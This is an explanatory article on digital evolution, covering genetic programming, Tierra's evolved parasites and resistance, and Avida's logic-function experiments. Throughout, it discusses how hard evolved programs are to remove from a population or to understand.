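# Open-ended evolution of programs in simulated environments, and why evolved software can be hard to remove or understand

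## How programs evolve inside a computer

Digital evolution is evolution among computer programs. A researcher sets aside part of a computer's memory for a population of small programs, arranges for them to multiply with occasional copying errors, and lets some multiply faster than others. Engineers use the method to get a working program without writing one. Biologists and researchers in artificial life (the attempt to build lifelike systems from non-living parts) use it to watch evolution faster and in more detail than they could in animals and plants. In both cases, nobody wrote the final programs, which raises the practical questions of whether people can get rid of them and whether they can work out what they do.

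The philosopher Daniel Dennett named three conditions under which evolution will occur in any material: replication, variation and differential fitness. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses his list and describes how programmers implement each condition. Replication can be as simple as copying a block of memory. Variation comes from a random-number generator that occasionally alters an element of the copy. Differential fitness means that some programs leave more copies than others, and systems produce it in two ways. In some, the experimenter writes a fitness function, a score that determines which programs the computer copies, much as a horse breeder picks the fastest horses. In others, there is no score, and the programs compete for limited memory or processor time.

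Researchers borrow the terms genotype and phenotype from biology. A program's genotype is its exact sequence of instructions, and its phenotype is what it does when it runs. Selection acts on the phenotype, and so affects which genotypes get copied. Many genotypes can share one phenotype, because different sequences of instructions can do the same job.

### One generation of genetic programming

Genetic programming breeds programs by mutation, recombination and selection on a fitness function. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) contains a run small enough to check by hand. The goal is a formula that matches x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. The computer stores each program as a tree, with one of the four arithmetic operations at each branching point and either x or a random constant between −5 and 5 at each tip.

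The score is an error. The computer runs each program at 21 values of x (−1.0, −0.9 and so on up to 1.0) and adds up the absolute differences from the right answers, so zero is perfect. The run starts from four random programs:

| Program as stored | Equivalent to | Error |
|---|---|---|
| (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | 7.7 |
| 1 + (x × x) | x² + 1 | 11.0 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 17.98 |
| x × (−1 − (−2)) | x | 28.7 |

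None of them is right, but some are less wrong, and that is enough for selection to work on. (The first program already carries a subtraction that does nothing. Genetic programmers call such a stretch an intron.)

The computer now fills four places in the next generation. It picks parents at random, favouring programs with low error but giving every program a chance. It picks the first program and copies it unchanged. It also picks the program 2 + 0, but mutates it by replacing the 2 with a randomly generated branch, which happens to be x ÷ x. The resulting program always equals 1, and the error drops from 17.98 to 11.0.

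Crossover fills the remaining two places. It copies one parent, cuts off a branch at random, and replaces it with a branch from another parent. One crossover replaces the x + 1 in the first program with an x from the fourth, which gives x − 0, a worse formula than the parent. The other starts from 1 + (x × x) and replaces one x with the branch x + 1. This gives 1 + ((x + 1) × x), which multiplies out to x² + x + 1. Its error is zero, so the run stops.

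Poli and colleagues chose favorable random outcomes for their example, and they say that real runs are far messier. They advise a population of at least 500 and report that most runs last between ten and fifty generations. Crossover traditionally produces about 90 percent of the children and mutation about 1 percent. The computer usually selects parents by tournament, drawing a few programs at random and making the best of them a parent. Because a tournament considers only how the programs rank, one outstanding program cannot flood the next generation with its children, and a mediocre one still has some chance of becoming a parent.

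A perfect score shows only that a program is correct on the cases tested. For example, a program might compute the correct formula plus the product of 21 factors, (x + 1.0)(x + 0.9) and so on down to (x − 1.0). At each of the 21 test values one factor is zero, so the added term vanishes and the error is still exactly zero. At x = 2, however, the right answer is 7, and the new formula is off by about 731,000. The fitness function gives both programs the same score, so someone has to read the code or test other values of x to tell them apart.

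### Selection without a score

In genetic programming, the surrounding software copies the programs; they never copy themselves. The biologist Thomas Ray thought this was a severe limitation. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he argued that such simulations can reach only what their predefined genes and criteria allow, and that selection by a designer's rule "can never be as creative as natural selection". He instead put the copying code inside the program.

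A self-replicator is a program that produces a working copy of itself when it runs. Researchers call such programs digital organisms when they copy themselves with errors and compete with other copies for processor time or memory. Ray, who built the Tierra system, compared processor time to energy and memory to living space. No one specifies which traits to favor. Programs that leave more copies become more common, and they may do so by using another program's code, as some did in Tierra.

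A small advantage goes a long way under these rules. Suppose a new variant multiplies by a factor of 1.10 each step and its rival by 1.05, and that there is one copy of the variant for every 1,000 of the rival. Each step multiplies the ratio of variant to rival by 1.10 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.048. After t steps the ratio is

ratio = (1 ÷ 1,000) × (1.10 ÷ 1.05)^t

and it reaches 1 when t = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 6.908 ÷ 0.0465, which is about 148 steps. For most of that time there is little to see. The variant makes up about 1 percent of the population at step 50 and still under 10 percent at step 100. By step 200 it makes up about 92 percent.

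When memory is full, neither population can keep growing, because old programs must be deleted to make room for new ones. The arithmetic still holds if both kinds are deleted at the same rate, since only the ratio between them matters. But it leaves out chance, and a variant with only one copy may be deleted before it can copy itself, however good it is.

The two kinds of selection can also operate in one system. In Avida, a platform that McKinley, Cheng and colleagues (2008) describe in *Harnessing Digital Evolution*, programs copy themselves and receive extra processor time for completing user-defined tasks. A program can spread by copying itself faster or by getting more processor time in which to copy.

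Ray wanted open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of adaptation instead of settling on an end state, and he reported that his organisms showed it. This is hard to establish because every experiment stops at some point, and the definition depends on what would happen if it continued. There is a stronger argument that many artificial systems are not open-ended. In *What Software Evolution and Biological Evolution Don't Have in Common*, Nehaniv, Hewitt and colleagues (2006) point to the rule by which a genotype determines a phenotype. If the experimenter fixes that rule rigidly, as in many artificial systems, evolution can explore only the small space of outcomes that the rule permits, such as formulas in x.

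### Virtual machines and brittle code

Ray's organisms ran on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, whose instructions the real processor could not execute directly. He gave three reasons for this design. Programs evolving in real machine code might turn into viruses or worms that would be "difficult to eradicate due to their changing 'genotypes'". Organisms written for one processor would become obsolete when it did. He also doubted that ordinary machine code could evolve at all.

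This last problem is called brittleness. Ray defines machine code as brittle if the ratio of working programs to possible programs is practically zero, so that almost any random change destroys the program. *The Genetic Language* (Ray, 1995) discusses the likely causes. Ordinary processors use instructions of roughly 16 to 32 bits, which allows tens of thousands to billions of patterns, mostly because the instructions contain numbers. Some of those numbers are addresses, as in "jump to address 112". If one bit of the address flips, execution can land at 96, in the middle of unrelated code. If an instruction is inserted just before the jump's target, the target moves down but the jump still goes to 112. Code is also brittle because some instructions make sense only in a certain order, and because some errors halt the whole machine where a processor designed to tolerate errors would skip to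 the next instruction.

Designers of evolving systems get around this by choosing a language in which a damaged program can still run. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, none of which contains a number, and every five-bit pattern is a valid instruction. Genetic programming relies on closure, which means that every operation must accept any value another operation might return. This is why the worked example uses "protected" division, which returns 1 when the divisor is zero.

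It is less clear than the standard account suggests how much of the difficulty in evolving programs comes from the programming language. Nehaniv and colleagues trace the observation of this difficulty to Friedberg, who in 1959 documented how hard it was to introduce random variation into conventional code. But Ray conceded that Tierra's success did not reveal the cause, since he had tested only one language and it evolved. Three more languages also evolved, in different patterns and to different degrees, and he still could not say which features were responsible.

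Ordinary software can also tolerate random changes fairly well. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, made random edits to 22 conventional programs, including the compression tool bzip2 and the search tool grep. Each edit copied, deleted or swapped whole statements of source code or whole assembly instructions (the readable form of machine code). They edited only the parts of each program that the tests ran. On average, 36.8 percent of the edited programs still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2 percent.

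Poor tests explain some of this result, since the large programs with patchy tests scored highest, but not all of it. Four small sorting programs, with tests that exercised every instruction, still averaged 26.7 percent. The team also checked 35 surviving variants of one of these programs by hand and found that all of them sorted correctly. Another paper, *Software is Not Fragile*, reports that up to 89 percent of single source-code changes that compile also run without error, though a program can run without error and still give the wrong answer.

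These findings and Ray's can both be true because they concern different kinds of damage. A random string of bits is almost never a program, but Schulte and colleagues rearranged instructions that were already legal. They made their edits before the assembler turned named jump targets into numeric addresses, so an inserted instruction could not send every later jump to the wrong place. Surviving an edit is also easier than evolving. A third of all edits can leave a program working even if no series of small, working changes would lead it to do anything new. The claim that machine code is too brittle to evolve is therefore fair for bit flips in a compiled file, but misleading for edits that keep each instruction intact.

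### Removal and understanding

Removing a program means eliminating every working copy and keeping it from returning. Understanding it means being able to say what the code does, and why, even in conditions that nobody has tried yet. Either is possible without the other. An operator can wipe a memory full of programs that no one has read, and someone can fully explain how a program copies itself without deleting any copies.

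Removing all the organisms on a virtual machine is trivial, because they are only data to the real computer and stopping the simulation stops them all. Ray wrote in a later paper that they "can not escape" for this reason. Removing one lineage while everything around it keeps running is harder, because deleting every exact match of a known genotype misses any copy that has mutated and still works. Removing nearly all of a lineage also achieves little. In the growth example, destroying 99.9 percent of the faster variant's copies when it reaches parity, while leaving its rival alone, returns the ratio to 1 in 1,000, and the variant catches up again about 148 steps later. Ray's warning about evolving code on real machines rests on the same reasoning, but it was a forecast that he designed his system to avoid testing.

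Lehman and colleagues note that computer science has established that for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. This limit applies whether or not a program evolved. It rules out a general method for predicting outcomes, but it does not make any particular program opaque. For example, 1 + ((x + 1) × x) is clear to anyone who remembers school algebra.

McKinley and colleagues analyzed a program that evolved in Avida, in a population that earned processor time by finding the largest identification number assigned to its organisms' cells and passing it around. Of the program's 85 instructions, 11 served only this task, 22 served only copying, one served both, and 51 had no effect on what the program did. The working instructions include a loop that keeps the program from reproducing until it receives a message containing a number larger than its own cell's, so anyone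 who tested it alone in an empty memory would have concluded that it could not copy itself.

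## Parasites and resistance among the programs of Tierra

Unlike Avida, Tierra has no tasks or rewards. Ray started each run with a single program that could only copy itself, then left the simulator running. Some organisms soon lost their copying code and used their neighbors' code instead, and organisms that resisted them appeared later. Ray traced several of these changes to particular instructions.

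### The soup and its rules

Tierra's soup is a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Each organism occupies a stretch of this memory and has its own simulated processor, which holds a few numbers in slots called registers and tracks which instruction comes next.

Tierra's instructions contain no numbers, so a program cannot jump to a place in memory by giving its address. Ray borrowed a solution from proteins, which bind to each other where their surfaces fit. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when a processor executes them, and programs use them as labels. If 0 and 1 stand for these two instructions, a jump followed by 0001 sends execution to the nearest 1110, the same pattern with the 0s and 1s swapped. The search runs outward in both directions, generally for no more than 200 to 400 instructions. If it finds no match, the system ignores the jump and records an error. An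 extra instruction between a jump and its target does not break the jump, because the search can still find the label. However, the nearest matching label may belong to another organism.

An organism can write only to its own block of memory and to a second block that it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and execute code anywhere in the soup, including other organisms' code. Ray compared this to a semi-permeable membrane.

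Two queues, the slicer and the reaper, determine how much processor time organisms get and when they die. The slicer gives each organism a short turn on the processor. Turns of equal length favor small organisms, which need fewer steps to copy themselves, while turns proportional to size favor neither small nor large ones. The reaper starts killing when organisms fill about 80 percent of the soup, and it always kills the organism at the top of its queue. Newborns join at the bottom, and an organism that makes errors moves up, so old and faulty programs tend to die first.

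Variation comes from three kinds of error. The system flips a random bit in the soup about once every 10,000 executed instructions. It also flips a bit in a new copy about once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally misfire, so that a command to add one adds two or nothing.

Ray wrote the first organism, the ancestor, to debug the simulator, and says that he designed no evolutionary potential into it. It has 80 instructions, of which 48 are labels or the patterns that search for them:

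| Instructions | What they do |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Mark the beginning with the label 1111 |
| 4–22 | Find the beginning and the end, and subtract to get the size |
| 23–38 | Reserve memory, call the copy routine, release the offspring, repeat |
| 40–74 | Copy the program one instruction at a time (the routine's label is 1100) |
| 75–78 | Mark the end with the label 1110 |

Instructions 39 and 79 only separate neighboring labels. The ancestor's first replication takes 839 steps, and each later one takes 813 because the ancestor does not measure itself again. After about 400,000 steps, there are about 375 organisms, and the reaper starts killing them.

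### A parasite from one flipped bit

Instruction 42 is the third element of the copy routine's label, 1100. If its lowest bit flips, the label becomes 1110, which is the label for the end of the program.

To measure itself, a newborn with this error finds its beginning, then searches forward for 1110 and stops at the false end. The false label finishes at instruction 43, and the program adds one more for the separator that normally follows, so it calculates its size as 45. It reserves 45 places for its offspring and copies only instructions 0 to 44. The offspring can measure itself, reserve memory and divide, but it has no copy routine. Ray named it 45aaa, where the number is the length and the letters record the order in which genotypes of that length appeared. The ancestor is named 80aaa under the same scheme.

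On its own, 45aaa cannot reproduce. Its call to the copy routine searches for 1100, and its own code no longer contains that label. If an intact organism lies within the search limit, though, the search succeeds there, and the parasite's processor runs the host's copy routine. That routine copies whatever the registers of the processor running it point to. These are the parasite's registers, with the parasite's location and size in them, so the host's code copies the parasite. Control then returns to the parasite, which releases its offspring. (The 80-instruction mutant that gave rise to 45aaa already needed a host too, because the flip had removed its only 1100.)

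A parasite harms its host only by competing for space. It takes none of the host's processor time and does not change its code. The parasite has an advantage in this competition because it is shorter. The ancestor's copy routine takes about ten steps per instruction, so a program with 35 fewer instructions saves about 350 steps on each copy. Where the slicer favors small organisms, parasites multiply until hosts become scarce. Then most parasites are too far from a copy routine, their calls fail, and the errors move them up the reaper's queue. The hosts recover and the cycle starts again, as with predators and prey.

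Ray also found that a parasite could change which other organisms survived. He ran a community of 20 sizes of host for 30 million steps with mutation turned off, and only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he started the same community again with the parasite 45aaa added, 16 sizes remained, including 45aaa. Because this is a single comparison, it doesn't show how often the effect occurs.

The parasite's origin matters for anyone who wants to remove it. A copy of the ancestor contains 400 bits, and one particular flip produces 45aaa. At Ray's higher rate of copying errors, the chance of that flip in any one birth is

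(80 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 400) = 1 in 5,000

and at his lower rate it is 1 in 12,500. With roughly 813 steps to a birth, the mutation should turn up every 4 to 10 million steps from copying errors alone. That fits reasonably well with Ray's report that parasites typically emerge within the first few million steps, since random flips elsewhere in the soup add to the rate. His laptop executed about 12 million steps an hour. If he had deleted every parasite and left a soup full of ancestors running, he could have expected the same parasite again within the hour.

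### Resistance, and ways around it

In some runs, organisms of 79 instructions took over for long periods, and parasites kept appearing but could not invade. Ray tested one of these organisms, 79aab, by placing a single parasite, 45aaa, between two copies of it. The parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared. When he used the ancestor instead of 79aab, host and parasite coexisted indefinitely.

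Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally overcame the hosts' resistance. Ray tested 15 genotypes of this length against 79aab, and 14 of them failed. The fifteenth, 51aao, settled into a stable cycle with the host. It was a direct descendant of 45aaa, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of instruction 39. It is much easier to find out that an evolved program defeats a defense than to find out how. Ray established both the resistance and 51aao's ability to overcome it by pitting organisms against each other. He explains each step of how the original parasite worked, but for 51aao he infers only that it had "evolved some way to circumvent the immunity".

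A more aggressive defense evolved in organisms that Ray called hyper-parasites. One of them, 80gai, differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions, and two changes account for its effect on parasites. First, the ancestor's copy routine ends by returning control to whichever program called it, but the routine in 80gai ends by jumping to 80gai's own reproduction loop, so a parasite's processor that enters the routine does not return to the parasite's code. Second, 80gai measures itself again after every copy. When the captured processor runs this code, it replaces the parasite's location and size in its registers with those of 80gai, and from then on it makes copies of 80gai.

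Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction without any code for identifying them. They trap the processor of any parasite that calls their copy routine and relies on getting control back, whatever the parasite's exact sequence. A mutation that hid a parasite from a search for known genotypes would not protect it from a hyper-parasite unless it also changed how the parasite used its host.

After the parasites died out, populations of closely related organisms remained, and some evolved to depend on one another. Organisms of 61 instructions, such as 61acg, can reproduce only in groups. When 61acg jumps back to measure itself, it searches for a label that is at its end rather than its beginning. If a similar organism lies just before it in memory, the jump lands at the end of that neighbor, and execution continues into the beginning of 61acg; otherwise the program fails. Ray thought this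 dependence evolved through selection for small size. These organisms are 24 percent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their labels have three elements instead of four. That leaves only eight possible labels, and catching one another's jumps lets the organisms use some labels for two purposes.

Cheaters then invaded. The cheater 27aab has only 27 instructions and sits between two cooperating organisms. When execution passes from one to the other, it runs through the cheater, which puts its own location and size into the registers. The cheater then passes control to the next organism, past the point where that organism would have measured itself, so the next organism's processor copies the cheater. It took about a billion steps to get from the first parasites to the cheaters.

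### Dead code, and variation without mutation

When the reaper kills an organism, it takes away the organism's processor and releases its memory but does not erase its code. The instructions stay in the soup until another organism writes over them. Because Tierra lets organisms execute code they do not own, a parasite within range can still use a dead host's copy routine.

Once a community became complex enough, it continued to evolve even without bit flips or faulty instructions, and Ray suspected that leftover code also contributed to this. Parasites copied sloppily and moved pieces of code between organisms, which sometimes rearranged whole programs. Ray had not worked out the mechanism, but he thought parasites probably could not distinguish between live code, dead code and the half-written code of unborn offspring. For instance, a parasite may be partway through running a dead host's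 copy routine when another organism overwrites that routine with its offspring.

The explanation is tentative, but the effect was strong enough to interfere with Ray's experiments. To study competition without evolution, he set the mutation rate to zero, but when parasites were present he also had to stipulate that organisms breed true. The origin of 51aao, the parasite that overcame resistance, may be another instance of the effect. A bit flip changes one instruction into another and cannot by itself add seven instructions, so 51aao must have gained its extra code in some other way.

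### Shorter copiers and unrolled loops

Parasites shortened their code by losing the ability to copy themselves, but some other organisms became far shorter than the ancestor and could still self-replicate. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports a complete self-replicator of only 22 instructions. It makes its first copy in 146 steps, while the ancestor takes 839, about 5.75 times as many.

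The 22-instruction program has its instructions in an order that a programmer would probably avoid. The command to release the offspring comes fourth, before the program has reserved memory or copied anything. On the first pass there is no offspring, so the command fails and the program carries on. It measures itself, reserves memory, makes the copy and returns to the beginning, where the same command now succeeds. Someone reading the listing from top to bottom could easily take the command for a mistake.

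In runs that differed only in their random numbers, the programs got stuck at different lengths. One run stopped at 22 instructions, and others at 27 and 30, where they did not improve even with much more time. Ray concluded that evolution could reach a good solution and then be unable to get easily to the best one. The programs improved fastest when a copying error occurred in each line of descent about once every four generations. At higher rates the programs often accumulated damage faster than selection could remove it, and whole communities died.

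A run of 15 billion steps produced an organism, 72etq, with a more intricate copy loop. An ordinary loop copies an instruction, moves on to the next pair of addresses and lowers a counter, but it also spends steps checking whether the counter has reached zero and jumping back to the top. Programmers sometimes reduce this overhead by "unrolling" the loop, which means writing out the useful work several times for each jump. The loop in 72etq is unrolled and copies three instructions on every pass.

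Its counter is harder to follow. The organism is 36 instructions long, but it doubles its measured size and reserves 72 places for its offspring. In that run the slicer gave each organism turns in proportion to the size of its block, so the unused half doubled this organism's processor time. The counter therefore starts at 72. To finish after 36 instructions, it must fall by two for every instruction copied, or six on each pass. But the loop contains only five subtractions. The sixth comes from an instruction that flips the counter's lowest bit. The counter is a multiple of six at the top of each pass, so it is always odd after five subtractions, and flipping the lowest bit of an odd number subtracts one.

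This instruction makes sense only to someone who has worked out the arithmetic around it. Anyone who counted only the five subtractions would conclude that the counter skips past zero and the copying never ends. Ray said the code was written in a style "that no human would use (unless perhaps very intoxicated)". He could still explain it because the program was only 36 instructions long and he had the complete listing.

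The meaning of labels could also change. In one run, organisms evolved with no label at their end. They found the positions of their beginning and of a label in their middle, subtracted one from the other to get half their size, and doubled the result. A tool that located organisms by their end labels would have missed them.

### More processors and more machines

In *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, Thearling and Ray (1994) extended Tierra with a command that splits an organism's processor into two, both of which run the same code. They thought of the processors as cells that share a genome. They also rewrote the ancestor so that two processors each copied half of it.

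With their first set of instructions, organisms became faster but never evolved a third or fourth processor, and they had no convenient way to divide work among processors. The researchers added commands for dividing up memory and started again from an 82-instruction ancestor. After about 215 million clock cycles, organisms with four processors replaced those with two and copied themselves about 30 percent faster. They had 52 instructions, compared with 44 for the two-processor organisms. Fifteen of the 52 had no effect on the algorithm and served as padding, because the four processors could share the copying only if the total length was a multiple of four. The organisms later shrank to 48, 44 and finally 40 instructions, with three pieces of padding left. Deleting any one of those three would have upset the division of work.

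In an earlier run, organisms appeared to copy themselves in two clock cycles, which was impossible even with the maximum of 16 processors. Thearling and Ray examined one and found that it immediately split into eight processors, then issued the command to release its offspring before making any. This worked because of a flaw in the simulator. An organism that split kept its unused processor time for its next turn, and three splits in a row saved just enough for one processor to make an entire copy before the next one started. Each processor released the offspring that the previous one had made. The first fix added a hidden penalty for splitting and seems to have held organisms at four processors. After a second fix removed the penalty, they quickly evolved up to the limit of 16.

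Thearling and Ray also described plans for a networked Tierra. Volunteers' computers would run the soup in the background, and organisms would be able to migrate between them. Idle processor time would be most plentiful at night, so they expected selection to favor organisms that kept moving to the dark side of the globe. The organisms would still be confined to virtual machines, but removing a lineage would be harder than in a single soup, because a copy that survived on any participating computer could migrate back to the others. In 1994 this was still a proposal, with preparations under way but no results.

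### The dispute over open-endedness

Ray's best evidence that Tierra's evolution was open-ended is the sequence from parasites to cheaters, because he designed none of these ways of life and each created the conditions for another. He also reported that one run of 2.56 billion steps produced organisms of 1,180 different sizes, 367 of which reached a population of at least five.

Variety alone does not settle the matter, because a high mutation rate will fill any system with short-lived novelties. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, proposed measuring whether new things last. Each genotype gets a counter that increases by one for every time step in which the genotype exists. The sum of the counters of all genotypes present at time t is the cumulative activity A(t), the number of genotypes is the diversity D(t), and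 the mean activity is

mean activity = A(t) ÷ D(t)

Suppose three genotypes have existed for 10, 40 and 250 steps. The cumulative activity is 300, the diversity is 3 and the mean is 100. If the oldest dies out, the cumulative activity drops to 50 and the mean to 25.

A genotype may also last by luck, so the researchers ran a control for each system in which births and deaths occurred at the same rates as in the real run, but chance decided which organisms reproduced and which died. Cumulative activity was negligible in the controls compared with the real runs, which suggests that the statistic detects adaptation.

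Bedau and colleagues applied the measure to two artificial systems, Evita and Bugs, and to the fossil record of families of organisms. Evita resembles Tierra but does not allow parasitism. Most of its improvements came at the beginning, after which the population drifted among genotypes that reproduced equally well. Bugs, in which simulated agents look for food on a grid, also settled down after a few innovations. In the fossil record, cumulative activity and diversity rose faster than linearly over the long term. They conjectured that Tierra would behave like the artificial systems.

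Evita is weak support for that conjecture, because it was built to exclude interactions between organisms, which drove most of what was new in Tierra. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) provided a better test the following year in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*. They sorted evolving systems into three classes, according to whether adaptive activity was absent, bounded or unbounded. In Echo, a system by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and exchange genetic material, activity was absent or bounded across a wide range of settings. Only the fossil record fell into the unbounded class, and the researchers suspected that no existing artificial system would fall into it.

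Neither study measured Tierra. Ray's results offer some support for a plateau, since the runs that selected for small size stopped at 22 to 30 instructions. When he selected for neither small nor large size, communities stayed near 80 instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps, then shifted within one or two million steps to organisms of about 400 to 800 instructions. The dominant sizes kept changing after that, but Ray had not seen a community move to a substantially different range. A similar objection applies to the multicellular runs, in which organisms evolved a third and fourth processor only after people had added suitable commands, and stopped at 16 processors because people had set that limit.

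The test has problems. Bedau and colleagues define a quantity as unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by the elapsed time, does not approach zero as time goes to infinity. Diversity that grew forever in proportion to the square root of time would therefore count as bounded. The fossil record, like any run, is finite, and it overrepresents recent periods because more of their fossils are available to study. Researchers must also decide in advance what to count. If evolution produces a new kind of unit, such as a group of organisms that reproduces as a whole, counters attached to genotypes may register it only indirectly.

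Two replies showed that artificial systems could pass the test. Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* describes a series of toy models, the last of which produced unbounded activity. He found this success underwhelming and concluded that open-ended evolution must require more than the statistics measure. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents that Actively Process and Transform Their Environment* reports that his system Geb also passed, but lists a more rigorous version of the test among the field's most important open problems. Maley's result is more damaging to the test, since his model passed without doing anything that looks much like life.

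*A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (Ray, 1995) still describes the approach as open-ended, but in it Ray concedes that digital life "remain[s] in [its] primordial state". This position is more defensible than his original claim. His experiments show that a simple self-copying program can give rise to several unplanned ways of life over about a billion steps, but not that new ones would keep appearing forever. A parasite can reappear within an hour even if they would not.

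## Evolved logic and behaviour under test in Avida

Tierra's organisms could run one another's code, which allowed parasites to evolve. This made experiments hard to control, because parasites kept rearranging programs even when Ray set the mutation rate to zero. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Avida keeps organisms apart and records every mutation, so researchers can trace an evolved program back to its ancestor one change at a time.

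### Separate organisms on a grid

Each organism in Avida has its own memory and simulated processor, with three registers and two stacks for storing numbers. Lecture slides from the University of Washington list the other main differences from Tierra. Avida restricts where a processor can go in the code, arranges whole organisms on a two-dimensional grid, and lets an organism affect only its nearest neighbors. It also inserts and deletes single instructions at random. When an organism divides, its offspring usually lands in one of the eight surrounding cells and replaces any organism already there.

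The bigger change is that Avida rewards organisms with extra processor time for completing tasks. The experimenter chooses the tasks but doesn't specify how organisms should complete them. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* gives the example of adding two numbers. An organism reads numbers from its environment, works on them and outputs a result, and its processor speeds up if the result is correct.

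Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which an unplanned copying error left some populations with programs about twice as long as the ancestor's 50 instructions. The ancestor's copy loop copies one instruction and then checks whether it was the last. In the lineage of the long programs, a mutation had added a second copy command to the loop, so the check came only after every two instructions. This makes no difference when the program has an even number of instructions. With 51, the 26th pass copies the last instruction and then the first one again, so the check misses the end. The loop continues until it has copied 102 instructions, and the offspring gets the whole program twice. The researchers investigated only because reviewers of their paper noticed that the data fell into two groups.

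### Rewards for nine logic functions

The microbiologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues used Avida to study how evolution produces complex features (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003, *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*). They rewarded organisms for performing nine logic functions, each of which takes one or two 32-bit strings and produces another. Only one of the 26 instructions in Avida's language performs logic. That instruction, NAND ("not and"), gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else. Organisms had to build every other function from it.

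| Function | Gives 1 where | Fewest NANDs | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | one chosen input is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | one chosen input is 1 and the other is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
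| EQU | the inputs match | 5 | 32 |

EQU, short for "equals", is the hardest. Take four-bit inputs A = 1100 and B = 1010, which match in the first and last positions, so that the right answer is 1001. Five NANDs are enough to produce it:

1. A NAND B gives 0111.
2. A NAND 0111 gives 1011.
3. B NAND 0111 gives 1101.
4. 1011 NAND 1101 gives 0110, which is XOR.
5. 0110 NAND 0110 gives 1001, which is EQU.

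A program also has to read the inputs, keep intermediate results in the right registers and output the answer. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions and could not copy itself. An organism received no reward if even one of the 32 bits was wrong, and could earn each reward only once in its life. The rewards multiplied, so an organism that performed all nine functions ran 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

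The team ran 50 populations under conditions that were identical except for the random numbers. Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor program 50 instructions long. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. Each birth introduced an average of 0.225 mutations, and each run lasted long enough for almost 16,000 generations at the ancestor's copying speed.

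EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 50 populations the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it evolved in none of them. These populations failed despite testing more genotypes on average (21.5 million, against 12.2 million with all the rewards). They tested more because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and without rewards for simpler functions, nothing preserved the pieces from which EQU could be built.

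However, no particular simpler function had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. The team also tried all 36 ways of removing the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall.

The researchers chose a complex function that could be built from simpler, useful ones. This might seem to bias the experiment toward success, but they reply that evolutionary theory requires such intermediate steps. The reply is fair, though the experiment shows only that a complex function can evolve when simpler ones are useful along the way. Whether they were useful in the evolution of, say, the eye has to be established by studying animals.

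### A lineage with harmful steps

Lenski and colleagues chose one of the 23 successful populations and followed the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common program at the end. Offspring differed from their parents at 344 steps along this line, and EQU appeared at the 111th. Of the first 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

Of the 18 harmful steps, 15 reduced fitness by less than 3 percent and two reduced it by more than half. One of those two disrupted copying, and the next mutation on the line repaired the damage. The other, at step 110, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had that genotype, yet the population's eventual winners descended from them because the next mutation produced EQU.

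To test whether the harmful mutation from step 110 had survived only because a very good one happened to follow, the researchers undid it in the first program that performed EQU. EQU disappeared, so the mutation was part of what made the function work. Under the experiment's reward scheme, losing NAND halved the organism's speed. The next mutation added EQU, which multiplied the speed by 32, but destroyed AND, which divided it by 4. Together the two mutations made the organism about four times as fast as it was before either, leaving aside any change in how efficiently it copied itself.

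The same thing happened in other populations, though not in most. In five of the 23, the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, undoing it eliminated EQU. Three cases are too few to show how much harmful mutations matter in general. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) tested this directly in *Experiments on the Role of Deleterious Mutations as Stepping Stones in Adaptive Evolution* by barring harmful mutations from some populations and allowing them in others. The populations that allowed them reached higher fitness.

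### What the knockouts found

To find out which instructions EQU depended on, Lenski and colleagues took the first program in the traced lineage that performed it and replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with a blank. Biologists call this kind of test a knockout. The program lost the ability to perform EQU in 35 of the 60 cases.

Of those 35 instructions, eight were already in the ancestor and 27 arose by mutation, 26 of them before any organism in the lineage performed EQU. The program also performed five simpler functions, and 22 of the 35 instructions were needed for at least one of them. Three were also essential for copying. EQU was therefore not a separate module that someone could remove or replace without affecting the rest of the program.

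EQU persisted in the population to the end of the run, even though damage to any one of 35 instructions would disable it in an individual program. Many mutants lost the function and, with it, a 32-fold advantage in speed, so they soon died out.

Across all 23 populations, EQU required between 17 and 43 instructions, with a median of 28. The lowest figure was suspicious because it was two below the length of the shortest program the researchers could write. They looked more closely and found that the evolved program was partly redundant. If two instructions can do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so a test that removes one at a time counts both as unnecessary. The knockout figures are therefore minimums. Removing instructions in pairs would detect the simplest kind of redundancy, but the number of tests grows quickly. A program of 60 instructions has 60 single knockouts,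 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples.

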